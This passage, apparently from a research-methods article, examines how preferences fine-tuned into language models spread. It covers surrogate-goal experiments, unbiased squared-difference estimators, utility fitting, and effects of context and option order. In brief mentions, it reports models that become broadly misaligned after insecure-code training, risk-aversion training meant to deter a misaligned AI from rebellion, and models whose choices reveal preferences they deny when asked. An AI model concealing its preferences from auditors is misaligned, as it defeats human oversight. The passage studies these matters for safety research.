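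These three variants train on 69 of the threat scenarios and test on the other 32. The split is random with respect to the kind of threat, so the test scenarios closely resemble the training ones. Variant D is the same as B except that it uses a stricter split. Its 69 training scenarios are all tagged "threat execution is immoral", meaning the default threat involves a moral wrong such as violence or lying. Its 32 test scenarios all lack this tag, so their default threats cause only economic harm.

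Variant D can reveal a preference that is too narrow. A model might learn to care about burnt money only where the alternative was a beating or a lie, and then ignore the same threat in a dispute over landing fees. That would defeat the purpose of a surrogate goal. But the change is fairly small, since every test scenario still contains a demand and a threat to burn money. Oesterheld and colleagues draw no separate conclusion from D, and they didn't try the reverse, training on economic harm and testing on moral wrongs.

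### Estimating a change from 20 answers

The researchers estimated a model's probability of giving in from 20 answers per scenario. Let p be the true probability that the model gives in to the default threat before they add the goal, and q the true probability that it gives in to the surrogate threat afterwards. Their main score is the average of (p − q)² over all scenarios, so a perfect method would score 0. To measure side effects, they use the same formula to compare the model's behaviour in the same situation before and after they add the goal.

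The obvious estimate replaces p and q with the observed proportions p̂ and q̂, each based on n answers. This estimate is too high on average, because p̂ and q̂ will usually differ by chance even when p and q are equal. The size of the error follows from a basic identity. For any random quantity Z, the average of Z² equals the square of Z's average plus its variance. With Z = p̂ − q̂ and independent answers, this gives

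E[(p̂ − q̂)²] = (p − q)² + Var(p̂) + Var(q̂).

The two variances are the unwanted part. For yes-or-no answers, Var(p̂) = p(1 − p)/n, but p is unknown. Simply putting p̂ in its place gives a value that is slightly too small, because

E[p̂(1 − p̂)] = p(1 − p) × (n − 1)/n.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the extra factor, so p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1) equals Var(p̂) on average. Subtracting this term and its counterpart for q̂ gives the unbiased estimator:

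corrected value = (p̂ − q̂)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1) − q̂(1 − q̂)/(n − 1).

Suppose a model gives in 10 times out of 20 before and 12 times out of 20 after. The naive value is (0.5 − 0.6)² = 0.01, and the corrected value is

0.01 − (0.5 × 0.5)/19 − (0.6 × 0.4)/19 ≈ 0.01 − 0.013 − 0.013 ≈ −0.016.

Sampling noise alone would produce a squared difference of about 0.026 here, more than the observed 0.01, so the apparent ten-point change is indistinguishable from noise. Since the model gave in 10 times before, it would have to give in at least 14 times afterwards for the corrected value to be positive, and even that would be weak evidence from a single scenario.

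The correction matters more when a study averages over many scenarios, because averaging doesn't cancel the naive error. If a model is undecided on every scenario (p = 0.5) and the goal hasn't changed it, its naive scores would still average 0.025. The square root of that is 0.16, so the model would appear to have shifted by 16 percentage points. The corrected scores would average zero.

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) derives the same correction to compare estimates of a model's confidence with its measured accuracy. There, the correction subtracts the same amount from every score, so the ranking of methods doesn't change. In the surrogate-goal experiment, it can change the ranking because the term for q̂ depends on the method. Suppose a model gives in to a threat 97% of the time. Without the correction, a method that preserved this rate exactly would score 0.0029 on average,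 while a method that made the model give in every time would score 0.0024 and look better.

The estimate of −0.016 is negative, although a true squared difference can't be. *Density-Difference Estimation* (2012) describes the same problem with a corrected distance between probability distributions, and suggests that replacing negative estimates with zero may be more accurate. This is reasonable for a final average, but doing it for each scenario before averaging would bring back the upward bias, because it would raise the negative estimates without lowering the ones that are too high.

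### One fine-tuned model, two verdicts

Oesterheld and colleagues tested the prompt-based methods on several models, so some entries below summarise results that differed between them.

| Test | Fine-tuning | Three-step method | Simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate threats: match to the target | Closest | Close second | Much worse |
| Default threats: change | None detected | None detected | Clear change |
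| Pointless threats: giving in more often | Generally no | No | Depends on the model |
| Non-threat scenarios: change | About 9% | 1% to 5% | Just over 5% with reasoning, over 10% without |
| Capability benchmarks | Little or no effect | Little or no effect | Large drops in some models |
| TruthfulQA | No harm found | No harm found | Worse in a few models |
| Persona statements: answers flipped | Few or none | None or almost none | A few |

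Fine-tuning looks successful on most tests. The model learned the target behaviour better than with any other method, its responses to ordinary threats stayed about the same, and its benchmark scores barely changed. But its choices about burning money shifted by about 9% in scenarios without threats, which suggests that the planted preference spread beyond threats. This is close to the 10% limit above which Oesterheld and colleagues consider shifts unacceptable in most circumstances. A study without these scenarios would have called the preference narrow.

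The training data probably explain much of the contrast. They included default and pointless threats with the correct responses, so good results on those rows show that the model learned what it was taught, not that the preference stayed narrow by itself. Of the tests that resemble the training data, only the non-threat scenarios covered a situation the training had left out, and the shift appeared there. Adding accidental fires and protest artists to the training data might reduce the shift, but the researchers would then need a new held-out test.

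Sample size may also contribute. The fine-tuned model had only 32 threat scenarios left for testing, against 1,216 non-threat scenarios. If the model were undecided on every scenario, the least favourable case, then with 20 answers per scenario the 95% margin of error on an average over 32 scenarios would be about 0.012 in squared terms, so a uniform shift of 11 points could go unnoticed. For 1,216 scenarios, the margin would be about 0.002, or a shift of 4 or 5 points. Real models are decided on many scenarios, so the true margins are probably smaller. Still, "none detected" on the default threats doesn't rule out a shift as large as the 9% found elsewhere.

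The 9% figure comes from fine-tuned models that also received the simple prompt (variant C). The prompt alone shifted choices by just over 5%, so fine-tuning can't account for the whole 9%. The experiment also had no neutral-trained baseline, so some of the shift might come from training on any set of threat scenarios.

The 9% figure is the square root of the average squared change, a measure that gives large changes extra weight. It could come from a shift of 9 points in every scenario, or from a shift of 90 points in one scenario out of a hundred and none in the others, because both have a mean square of 0.0081. In the first case, the model would be slightly biased everywhere. In the second, the average change would be only 0.9 points, but the model would have reversed its decision in about 12 of the 1,216 scenarios, which might all involve the same kind of situation.

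The mix of scenarios can also hide an effect concentrated in one type. Accidents make up 78% of the non-threat set. If the goal changed only the choices about people who burn money on purpose, an overall figure of 9% would mean a shift of about 19 points in those scenarios. Interference would also be most objectionable there, since the owner of cash in an accidental house fire may well want an agent to rescue it.

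### Why the three-step method stays narrow

The three-step method has fewer side effects because the model answers exactly as it would have without the surrogate goal when the first step finds no threat to burn money. Only a false alarm in that step can change the model's behaviour when there is no such threat. The measured shifts of 1% to 5% have standard deviations of about the same size, so they may be partly noise.

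The method therefore shows that an agent can have a surrogate goal with few side effects, but it provides little evidence about how planted preferences spread, because the model that makes the final decision has no new preference and just receives a different question. Oesterheld and colleagues recommend this method, and it may be the better engineering choice, but anyone asking whether fine-tuning can produce a narrow preference has to look at the fine-tuned models.

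The simple prompt told the models outright to ignore burning money outside threats, but their choices still shifted. Its other side effects differed between models of similar ability. Claude 3 Opus did much worse on the capability benchmarks, mainly because it refused more questions. GPT-4's benchmark scores didn't drop, but it refused far more of the persona statements. Side-effect tests on one model therefore don't reliably predict the results for another, even when both receive the same instructions.

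### What the experiment leaves open

All the fine-tuning used only GPT-3.5, in April 2024. How far a habit spreads may depend on the model's size. Among the models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code, larger ones tended to become more broadly misaligned (r = 0.67). If harmless goals also spread further in larger models, which is far from certain, the GPT-3.5 results may understate the side effects in today's much more capable models.

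The comparison between methods is also weaker on GPT-3.5 than on the other models. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the plain three-step method produced answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning's narrow lead on surrogate threats therefore has no clean comparison on the same model.

Nobody outside OpenAI can easily repeat the experiment on the original model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists a shutdown date of 28 September 2026 for the version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers used, and 23 October for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5. OpenAI will stop accepting new self-serve fine-tuning jobs from its remaining customers on 6 January 2027. A replication will need a different model, preferably one with public parameters so that others can repeat the tests.

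The persona test lost most of its data because the models often refused to say whether they agreed, and the researchers kept only statements that every combination of model and method had answered. This left 197 of 2,200 statements. Nearly a quarter of those (45) concern deferring to experts, and none concern a desire for wealth, the persona with the most obvious link to money. The selection is also biased, because when a method made one model refuse a statement, that statement was dropped for every model and method. The researchers report changes in refusal rates separately, which is how they show GPT-4's increase. Even if no answers had flipped among 197 independent statements, the true flip rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

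Some possible side effects fall outside all nine tests. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that interventions to keep methods like surrogate goals available could make a model delay commitments that would have helped. The threat scenarios can't detect this, because each one ends after a single decision to give in or refuse.

Readers also can't calculate a transfer ratio from the scores, because the main score measures how close the model came to its target, not how far it moved from its starting point. A model that already gave in to surrogate threats at nearly the right rate could score well after hardly changing. Publishing how often the model gave in to surrogate threats before training would fix this, and would let readers compare the 9% shift with the intended change.

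Finally, squaring removes the direction of a change. If the fine-tuned model became 9 points more likely to save banknotes in every scenario, its score would be 0.0081. It would get the same score if it became 9 points less likely to save them in every scenario, or 9 points more likely in half the scenarios and 9 points less likely in the other half. Only the first result looks like a dislike of burnt money spreading beyond threats. The last could mean that training had made the model's judgement more erratic. For the pointless threats, Oesterheld and colleagues averaged the signed changes. Doing the same for the non-threat scenarios would show whether choices moved towards saving the money on average. The squared score would still be needed, because opposite shifts could cancel out in that average.

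## Asking a model what it prefers and watching what it chooses

In the surrogate-goal experiment, models described themselves in response to the persona statements and made decisions in the threat scenarios. Training could change how a model describes itself without changing what it decides, or the reverse. For example, a model fine-tuned on the spreadsheet stories might pick spreadsheet jobs but still answer, when asked, that it enjoys all work equally. So how far a preference seems to have spread depends partly on whether researchers ask the model about it or observe its choices.

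The methods below run from the most direct question to observation of a model that is busy with something else.

| Method | Example | What it can miss | What it can create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | "What kind of work do you enjoy?" | Preferences the model has learned to deny | Opinions invented to answer the question |
| Numerical rating | "Rate this task from 0 to 10" | Differences between tasks with equal ratings | Shifts from a new habit of giving extreme scores |
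| Forced choice | "Task A or task B?" | Indifference | Preferences where there were none |
| Choice with a consequence | Pick a task, then do it | Preferences too weak to outweigh the consequence | Choices that only reflect length or difficulty |
| Unprompted behaviour | A spreadsheet suggested in a chat about a wedding | Weak preferences, which rarely show | Apparent likings that are really beliefs about what helps the user |

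Forced choice is the most common of these methods, and its main weakness is that it records a preference even when a model would otherwise answer "equal" or "depends". In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, first in the abstract and then in written dilemmas. When those two answers were available, every model used them for at least 48% of the abstract comparisons, and some used them for nearly all.

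The extra options also changed how well the models' stated values seemed to match their choices. In Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation between abstract values and choices in the dilemmas was about 0.2 when neither set of questions allowed a neutral answer. It rose to about 0.7 when the researchers allowed neutral answers to the abstract questions and dropped them from the ranking. When they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because few decisive answers remained. A study of a planted preference could offer a neutral option before and after training, to see whether training changed the model's preference or only made it more likely to choose a non-neutral answer.

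### Turning choices into a utility scale

Pairwise choices become more useful when they fit on a single scale. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or seeing global poverty fall by 10%, and asked which they would prefer, with only "A" or "B" allowed as an answer. They repeated each question, swapped the order of the options and fitted a random-utility model to the results. In this kind of model, the utility of an option o varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). The probability of choosing x over y is then

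P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Fitting means searching for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices.

Suppose a model chooses a spreadsheet over a sudoku 69% of the time, and a sudoku over a letter of condolence 69% of the time. If every variance is ½, the square root of the sum of two variances is 1, and since Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.69, the means in each of these two pairs must be 0.5 apart. We can put the letter at 0, the sudoku at 0.5 and the spreadsheet at 1. The scale then predicts that the model will pick the spreadsheet over the letter Φ(1) ≈ 84% of the time, although that comparison wasn't used to fit it. If the model does, one scale describes all three choices.

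Now suppose the model picks the spreadsheet over the sudoku, the sudoku over the letter, and the letter over the spreadsheet, each 67% of the time. These choices are intransitive, and no scale can reproduce them because the three differences in means add up to zero and so can't all be positive. With equal variances, the best fit puts all three tasks at the same point and predicts 50% for every pair. The model would look indifferent, although it favors one task two to one in every pair.

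A cycle like this can arise even if every choice follows a consistent ranking. A model that used each of three rankings a third of the time (spreadsheet, sudoku, letter; sudoku, letter, spreadsheet; letter, spreadsheet, sudoku) would produce exactly these percentages. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains unstable choices as a mixture of several rankings inside one model. If fine-tuning changed only one of the rankings, a single preference scale would make the change harder to see.

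Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes and found that cycles were rare in the largest models, occurring in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. Fine-tuning could make a model's choices less consistent. Its utilities would then move closer together, and a trained-in preference might look weaker than it is.

When they had no clear preference, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever option came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference. Their evidence is that the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better after averaging over both orders, which turns "always A" into 50–50. But averaging would also help if the models were simply biased towards one letter, strongly enough to hide weak preferences. A small trained-in preference could then exist while the recorded choices stayed at 50–50. Measuring the probabilities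 of A and B, as the spreadsheet experiment did, can detect such a preference before it changes any answers.

### Trained utilities on unseen choices

Mazeika and colleagues also trained preferences into a model. They simulated a citizens' assembly by having Llama 3.3 70B answer each question as six simulated Americans, with profiles drawn from census data. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match the share of votes for each option. On 2,550 questions left out of training, the 8B model agreed with the assembly's majority 73.2% of the time before training and 90.6% afterwards.

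The experiment was only a mild test of the researchers' claim that the result generalises to new scenarios. Each question paired two of 373 outcomes, and the researchers held out a fifth of the questions rather than a fifth of the outcomes. On average, each outcome appeared in about 55 of the 10,196 training questions. A model that had learned how the outcomes ranked could judge a new pair without extending the assembly's values to anything unfamiliar. Holding out whole outcomes, or whole subjects such as healthcare, would have tested spread more directly.

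Researchers also checked whether the model's utilities predicted its answers to open questions, such as which painting it would save from a burning museum. The largest untrained models chose the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 36.6% before training and 30.0% after, so its new utilities predicted its free answers slightly less well than the old ones had.

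### Choices with consequences

Most forced choices are hypothetical, since nothing happens to the model after it answers. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model picked between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as converting 20 or 40 numbers to Roman numerals, and then did the version it picked. Models generally picked the short version more often for tedious jobs than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors, even when the answers would have been equally long.

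In a second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was −310 points on the Elo scale, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14% of the time.

The design borrows from economics, where people choose more carefully when they have to live with the result. That reasoning assumes the chooser cares about the consequence, and nobody knows whether writing a longer answer is a burden to a model. Wang and colleagues treat output length only as the best available stand-in for effort. Choices differed between tedious and creative work of equal length, which is some evidence that they depend on more than length. This step would be easy to add to the spreadsheet experiment by having the model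 write the budget or the letter of condolence after choosing it.

Preferences measured in one setting may not guide behaviour in another. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models without a special persona seemed to give more weight to other people and the environment in questions designed to measure preferences than in strategic games, where they favoured their own payoff. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) found better agreement between what models said they liked and where they went in a virtual environment. In a second experiment, however, changes to the set-up generally changed the models' responses.

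Nottingham, who co-wrote *Mind the Gap*, lists three places to look for revealed preferences: games and other agent environments, logs of real conversations, and realistic invented scenarios. Logs come closest to unprompted behaviour, but usually only developers have them. Wang and colleagues instead let models write whatever they liked. Of 400 essays, 336 had a contemplative tone. The researchers then worked backwards to questions that would call for such essays, and nearly every model preferred these to ordinary questions from users. The models' free writing and forced choices agreed, which is stronger evidence than either alone.

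### Costs implied by decisions

A choice can reflect a belief as well as a preference. If a fine-tuned model recommends a spreadsheet for planning a wedding, training may have given it a preference for spreadsheets or a belief that they work well for weddings. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by measuring beliefs and decisions independently.

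They gave models clinical details about a patient and asked for the probability of a condition, such as diabetes or structural heart disease. Separately, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They assumed that each kind of outcome has a cost: c_FP for a false positive (diagnosing a healthy patient), c_FN for a false negative (missing an illness) and c_defer for deferring. If the model believes that the patient is ill with probability p, the expected costs are

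diagnose: (1 − p) × c_FP  
rule out: p × c_FN  
defer: c_defer.

The model's choices needn't be perfectly consistent. The probability of each action a is

P(a) = exp(−cost(a)) / Σ exp(−cost(a′)),

where the sum runs over all three actions, so cheaper actions are more likely. The researchers then found the costs that made the observed decisions most probable. Only the ratios between costs have a meaning here, because a model with high costs and very noisy choices looks the same as one with low costs and less noise.

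A model that never defers must either diagnose an illness or rule it out. Diagnosing has the lower expected harm when p, the probability of illness, is above c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN), where c_FP is the harm of a false alarm and c_FN is the harm of a missed illness. If the model starts diagnosing once p passes 20%, it is acting as though a missed illness were four times as bad as a false alarm. A stated view that the two mistakes are equally bad would be inconsistent with those decisions.

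Yamin and colleagues asked the models to state their costs, both in general and for a specific patient. The table shows how often the models' actual decisions matched the best action under the stated costs and under the fitted costs.

| Model | Stated in general | Stated for the case | Fitted to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
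| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |

The costs stated by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning predicted its decisions less well than picking one of the three actions at random, which would match a third of them. The comparison favours the fitted costs somewhat, since the researchers chose them to explain those same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time, which a very low cost of deferring can explain without revealing much about how the model weighs the two errors. Llama's case-specific self-reports did about as well as the fitted costs.

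The researchers also told the models which costs to use and estimated their costs again. The estimated cost ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often too little or too far. For GPT-5, they moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning; this happened most often for DeepSeek. Adding the correct probability to the prompt, which should have changed only beliefs, also changed the implied costs and made the models more decisive. Fine-tuning could have the same kind of side effect as these prompts. A researcher who trains in a preference and records only choices can't tell whether the model's beliefs also changed.

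### Models trained to take risks

Self-description looks more reliable in experiments that train models on one consistent kind of choice. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make risky or safe choices. The models could then report their own attitude to risk, according to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). This is a form of spread, from the models' choices to their descriptions of themselves.

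The model's self-description could come from something like self-knowledge. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data, and adjusted their predictions when their behaviour changed. There could also be a simpler explanation, since *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* finds that the effect of such fine-tuning often amounts to adding one fixed vector to the model's internal activity. A vector that favours risk could make a model both choose gambles and call itself bold, without the model examining its own choices. Either way, the self-description is evidence about the training. It may be weak evidence about other areas of behaviour, because *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) finds that this kind of self-awareness is specific to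 the domain of training.

In an informal follow-up, a model trained on risky economic choices came to prefer alternative media that promote conspiracy theories. The preference may have spread less far than this suggests, because the training data also covered risks outside economics. A critic also pointed out that many of the trained answers went against conventional advice. The model may therefore have learned to be contrary, which would explain its preference for fringe media. Training on risks that most people would recommend, such as leaving a dull job for a promising one, would help distinguish a preference for risk from contrariness.

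*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* describes an attempt to make the opposite preference, caution about risk, spread. The researchers hope that an AI system with bad goals would still choose cooperation over rebellion if it disliked gambling with resources. Developers can train only on small stakes, so the caution has to carry over to enormous ones. The researchers used several methods to make Qwen3-8B cautious about low-stakes gambles, then gave it very high-stakes choices. With the best method, a version of supervised fine-tuning, it chose the safe option 70% of the time. The figure was 52% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 39% when the researchers steered the model's internal activity instead. The caution also extended partly to gambles over other goods, such as human lives. The researchers consider these big improvements, but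 choosing the safe option only 70% of the time, even in hypothetical choices, would make a weak safeguard.

### Choosing a trait to act out

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, avoided self-reports because earlier studies had found only a weak link between how models describe their personality and how people perceive it. They fine-tuned three small models to adopt each of 11 personas, including loving, sarcastic and malicious ones. To measure the effect, they told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which it had chosen. The model answered an ordinary user's message, and a judge model decided which trait it had picked.

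They repeated this 25,000 times for a list of about 150 traits and turned the results into Elo scores. Each trait appeared in over 300 trials but each possible pair in only about two, so the scores depend on the assumption that one scale fits all the choices. The instructions had three versions, which told the model to pick either the trait it would most like to adopt, the one that felt most like itself, or one at random.

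The list includes many traits not used in training, so the test can detect side effects nobody thought to look for. Training a loving persona raised gentle and contemplative traits and lowered arrogant ones, although the training principles described only the desired traits. It also made the three models more alike, raising the average rank correlation between their trait scores from 0.44 to 0.87.

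The test may not measure choice. A model that ignored the instructions and answered every message lovingly would get almost the same scores, because the judge has to name one of the two traits and would pick the gentler one. Researchers could check for this by ordering the model to adopt a particular trait and seeing whether it still can. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, also wrote the example answers for the training, so it may be unusually good at recognising loving replies that resemble its own examples. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge a risk of circularity and recommend human raters and other judges.

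### Saying without doing, and doing without saying

Suppose a model says it prefers spreadsheets, but nothing in its behaviour reflects this. The argument against calling this a preference is that researchers mostly want to know about preferences so they can predict actions. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) start from this concern in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, pointing out that fears about misaligned AI assume that models' preferences influence what they do.

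*Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that every model in the study had coherent forced-choice preferences, such as for saving more lives. The researchers then tested whether a preferred outcome could motivate a model in a competition. According to Wang and colleagues, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to improve models' work by appealing to the models' preferences and found no reliable effect. If the prospect of saving lives doesn't make a model write a better essay, its ranking of outcomes may only reflect what it knows about people's values.

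The best reply is that a preference needn't affect effort. The helper in the spreadsheet stories dislikes consoling people but still gives them good advice. A model that had learned to behave exactly like the helper would choose spreadsheet work whenever it could and work equally hard on everything, so a test of effort would miss its preference. Incentive tests also have to be believable. In a discussion of *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a reader observed that it is hard to convince a model that lives depend on its essay while keeping the task realistic.

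A model can also act on a preference it doesn't report. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in some countries more than in others, and Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny this when asked. There is a strong argument for believing the choices, because the model's decisions affect people regardless of what it says about itself.

Choices alone rarely show what a model's preference is for. A model that chooses spreadsheet tasks over conversations about grief might like tables, prefer short answers or be wary of distressed people, and the preference would spread differently in each case. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their results could reflect features correlated with the ones they labelled. Asking the model to describe its preference might narrow the options, as it did for risk, but the answer can be misleading, as the stated costs in the medical experiment were.

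When researchers plant a preference in a model, they can measure how much training shifts its self-descriptions and its choices without settling what counts as a real preference. If self-descriptions shift by 30 points and choices by 2, training has mostly changed what the model says about itself, and an auditor who relied on asking the model what it prefers would raise a false alarm. The same auditor would miss the preference if the two numbers were reversed.

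## The same test under other wordings and system prompts

A model's self-descriptions and choices both depend on how researchers ask for them. Suppose a fine-tuned model picks a spreadsheet task over another task when asked which it would prefer, but not when asked which it would rather do first. Training may have changed its answer to one particular question and little else. The order of the options can also affect the answer, as can the setting, such as whether the model is chatting with a user or writing a news article. A test with one wording in one setting can't distinguish a broad preference from these effects.

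### Swapping the options

The usual remedy for order effects is to average over both orders, as the spreadsheet and utility experiments did. The bias can come from an option's position or from the letter attached to it. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews evidence that the letter often matters more. In one experiment, removing the letters from a multiple-choice exam cut a measure of GPT-3.5's uneven answering from 5.5 to 1.0. Randomising the order spreads the bias evenly over the options but doesn't remove it, nor does telling the model that the order is random.

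Order also affects judge models. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each made 1,200 comparisons in both orders and had to name a winner every time. GPT-OSS-120b reversed its verdict in 24% of the comparisons by picking the same position both times, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%. A judge choosing at random would do so 50% of the time, so the 53% could reflect a strong position bias, near-random verdicts, or both. Counting "first both times" and "second both times" separately would help distinguish these explanations, because random verdicts produce about equal numbers of each.

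When a test has more than two options, controlling for their order takes more than a swap. *CCD-Bench* (2025) offered 17 models ten answers to each dilemma and rotated them so that every answer appeared equally often in every position. The models still slightly favored the first position. For example, the answer representing Confucian Asia received 15.6% of its selections when it came first, compared with the 10% expected if position had no effect. Because every answer came first equally often, this advantage had little effect on the comparison between answers.

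As the utility experiments showed, a model that always picks the same letter appears indifferent when its answers are averaged over both orders of the options. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas about values, 20 times with the options in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, so it chose each option 50% of the time. On the same dilemma, Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options changed places, and chose the same option 93% of the time.

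Won and colleagues recommend reporting how many questions are "position-locked", meaning that the model's most frequent letter is the same in both orders. Some questions will be locked by chance. With 20 answers in each order, a model equally likely to pick either letter gives mostly "A" 41% of the time, mostly "B" 41% of the time, and otherwise ties, so the same letter wins in both orders on about 2 × 0.41² ≈ 34% of questions. Opus was locked on 11 of the 18 dilemmas, which is hard to attribute to chance, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on all 18. Claude Sonnet 5 was locked on nine, which could be chance.

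How often Opus was locked also depended on how the researchers ran it. It was locked on 61% of the dilemmas through Anthropic's subscription client, 39% through the plain API, and 22% with reasoning switched on.

A lock like this could make a planted preference look stronger than it is. Suppose a model already prefers spreadsheets, but its habit of answering "B" hides the preference and keeps its average at 50%. Fine-tuning on almost any data might break the habit. If the average then rose to 70%, a before-and-after comparison would show a 20-point shift, even though training had only revealed an existing preference. Reporting the locked share before and after training would help readers detect this error.

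### Paraphrases and settings

Researchers can test the effect of wording by writing several versions of a question with the same meaning, called a paraphrase set, and running the whole test on each version before and after training. The number of versions matters more than the number of repeats. In an invented example, four wordings show shifts towards spreadsheets of 28, 26, 22 and 4 points. The mean is 20 and the standard deviation is about 11, so the standard error of the mean is 11/√4 ≈ 5.5, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 37 points. Asking each question a thousand more times would hardly narrow that interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from having tested only four wordings.

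Paraphrasing a prompt doesn't change its setting, which varies a great deal in practice. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied what they call the deployment context, the larger task a model is doing when it makes a choice. They asked five models to compare 15 countries on six traits. Four were subjective (better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people and a more interesting culture), and two, democracy and life expectancy, have established measures. The models made the comparisons while answering a plain question or writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. With 105 pairs of countries, six traits, five contexts, 20 repeats and two orders, each model received 126,000 prompts.

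For each trait, the researchers tested whether a model's choices differed between each pair of contexts. The choices differed significantly in 37% of comparisons overall, with the fewest differences for Llama 3.1 8B (15 of 60) and the most for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (33 of 60). On Llama 3.3 70B, they also tried a paraphrase of the instructions and several temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is.

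| What changed (Llama 3.3 70B) | Comparisons with a significant difference | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

At the threshold the researchers used, about 5% of comparisons would be significant by chance, so the temperature result is what we would expect if temperature had no effect. The paraphrase result could also be due to chance. But a separate test on the countries' ranks, corrected for the number of comparisons, found an effect of wording in 8.9% of cases and an effect of context in 35.6%.

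Trhlik and colleagues also conclude that context matters more than option order, but their evidence is less direct. They asked every question with the options in both orders and kept only the decisions that stayed the same, about 80% of the total. This controls for order but doesn't measure how much order changes the rankings.

The paraphrase was also mild. It kept the questions about countries and changed a few words in the surrounding instructions, so that the model was "composing" a Reddit post instead of "writing" one. The researchers tried only one alternative version, on one model. A freer paraphrase might have shifted the rankings further, so the result doesn't set an upper limit on the effect of wording.

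Context still has a large, systematic effect. On the subjective traits, Llama 3.3 70B ranked Global North countries an average of 2.68 places higher than Global South countries when it answered a plain question, but only 0.67 places higher in vlog scripts. Paraphrasing never changed the gap by more than about a third of a place. All five models favored the Global North more than their own average with the plain question and less in the vlog scripts, so the plain question is another context rather than a neutral midpoint.

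Part of the effect may be role-play. A model writing a vlog might choose the country it expects a vlogger's audience to like, without any change in its own preferences. Trhlik and colleagues leave this open. They did rule out written reasoning as the source, because when Llama 3.3 70B had to answer at once, contexts differed in 41 of 60 comparisons, up from 22 with written reasoning. Someone who only wants to know what a deployed model will recommend doesn't need to know whether the effect is role-play. It matters more for a claim that training has changed a general preference, since if the effect is role-play, the claim rests on how the model behaves in one role.

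The strength of a preference can change across contexts even when its rank barely does. In a smaller version of the utility experiment by Mazeika and colleagues, with 50 outcomes, the rankings from five contexts had an average correlation of 0.96. The implied exchange rates between outcomes, such as how much money is worth one life, varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest of the five rates was 2.47 times the smallest. That figure exaggerates the difference because it compares the extremes of five noisy estimates. The typical ratio between two contexts was 1.55.

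Anyone measuring a planted preference therefore needs a "before" figure for each context, as in this invented example.

| Share choosing spreadsheets (invented) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 36% | 66% | +30 points |
| While writing a news article | 45% | 60% | +15 |
| While writing a vlog script | 60% | 62% | +2 |

Training hardly changed the model's choices in the vlog, where it already favoured spreadsheets. The "after" column alone would hide this, because it shows a strong preference in every context. Before training, the figure was 24 points higher in the vlog than for the plain question, a larger difference than training made in the news article. A trained-in shift of 15 points can therefore be real and still be smaller than the ordinary effect of changing the setting.

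### Training under one system prompt and testing under another

The models in the country study had no planted preference, but Zhao and colleagues planted behaviours in theirs. They started with two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, and fine-tuned a separate copy of each for every combination of four behaviours and 15 system prompts, making 120 models in total. Some prompts are generic, like "You are a helpful assistant". Others ask the model to be a secretary, an angel or an alchemist's homunculus, and one is a string of random characters.

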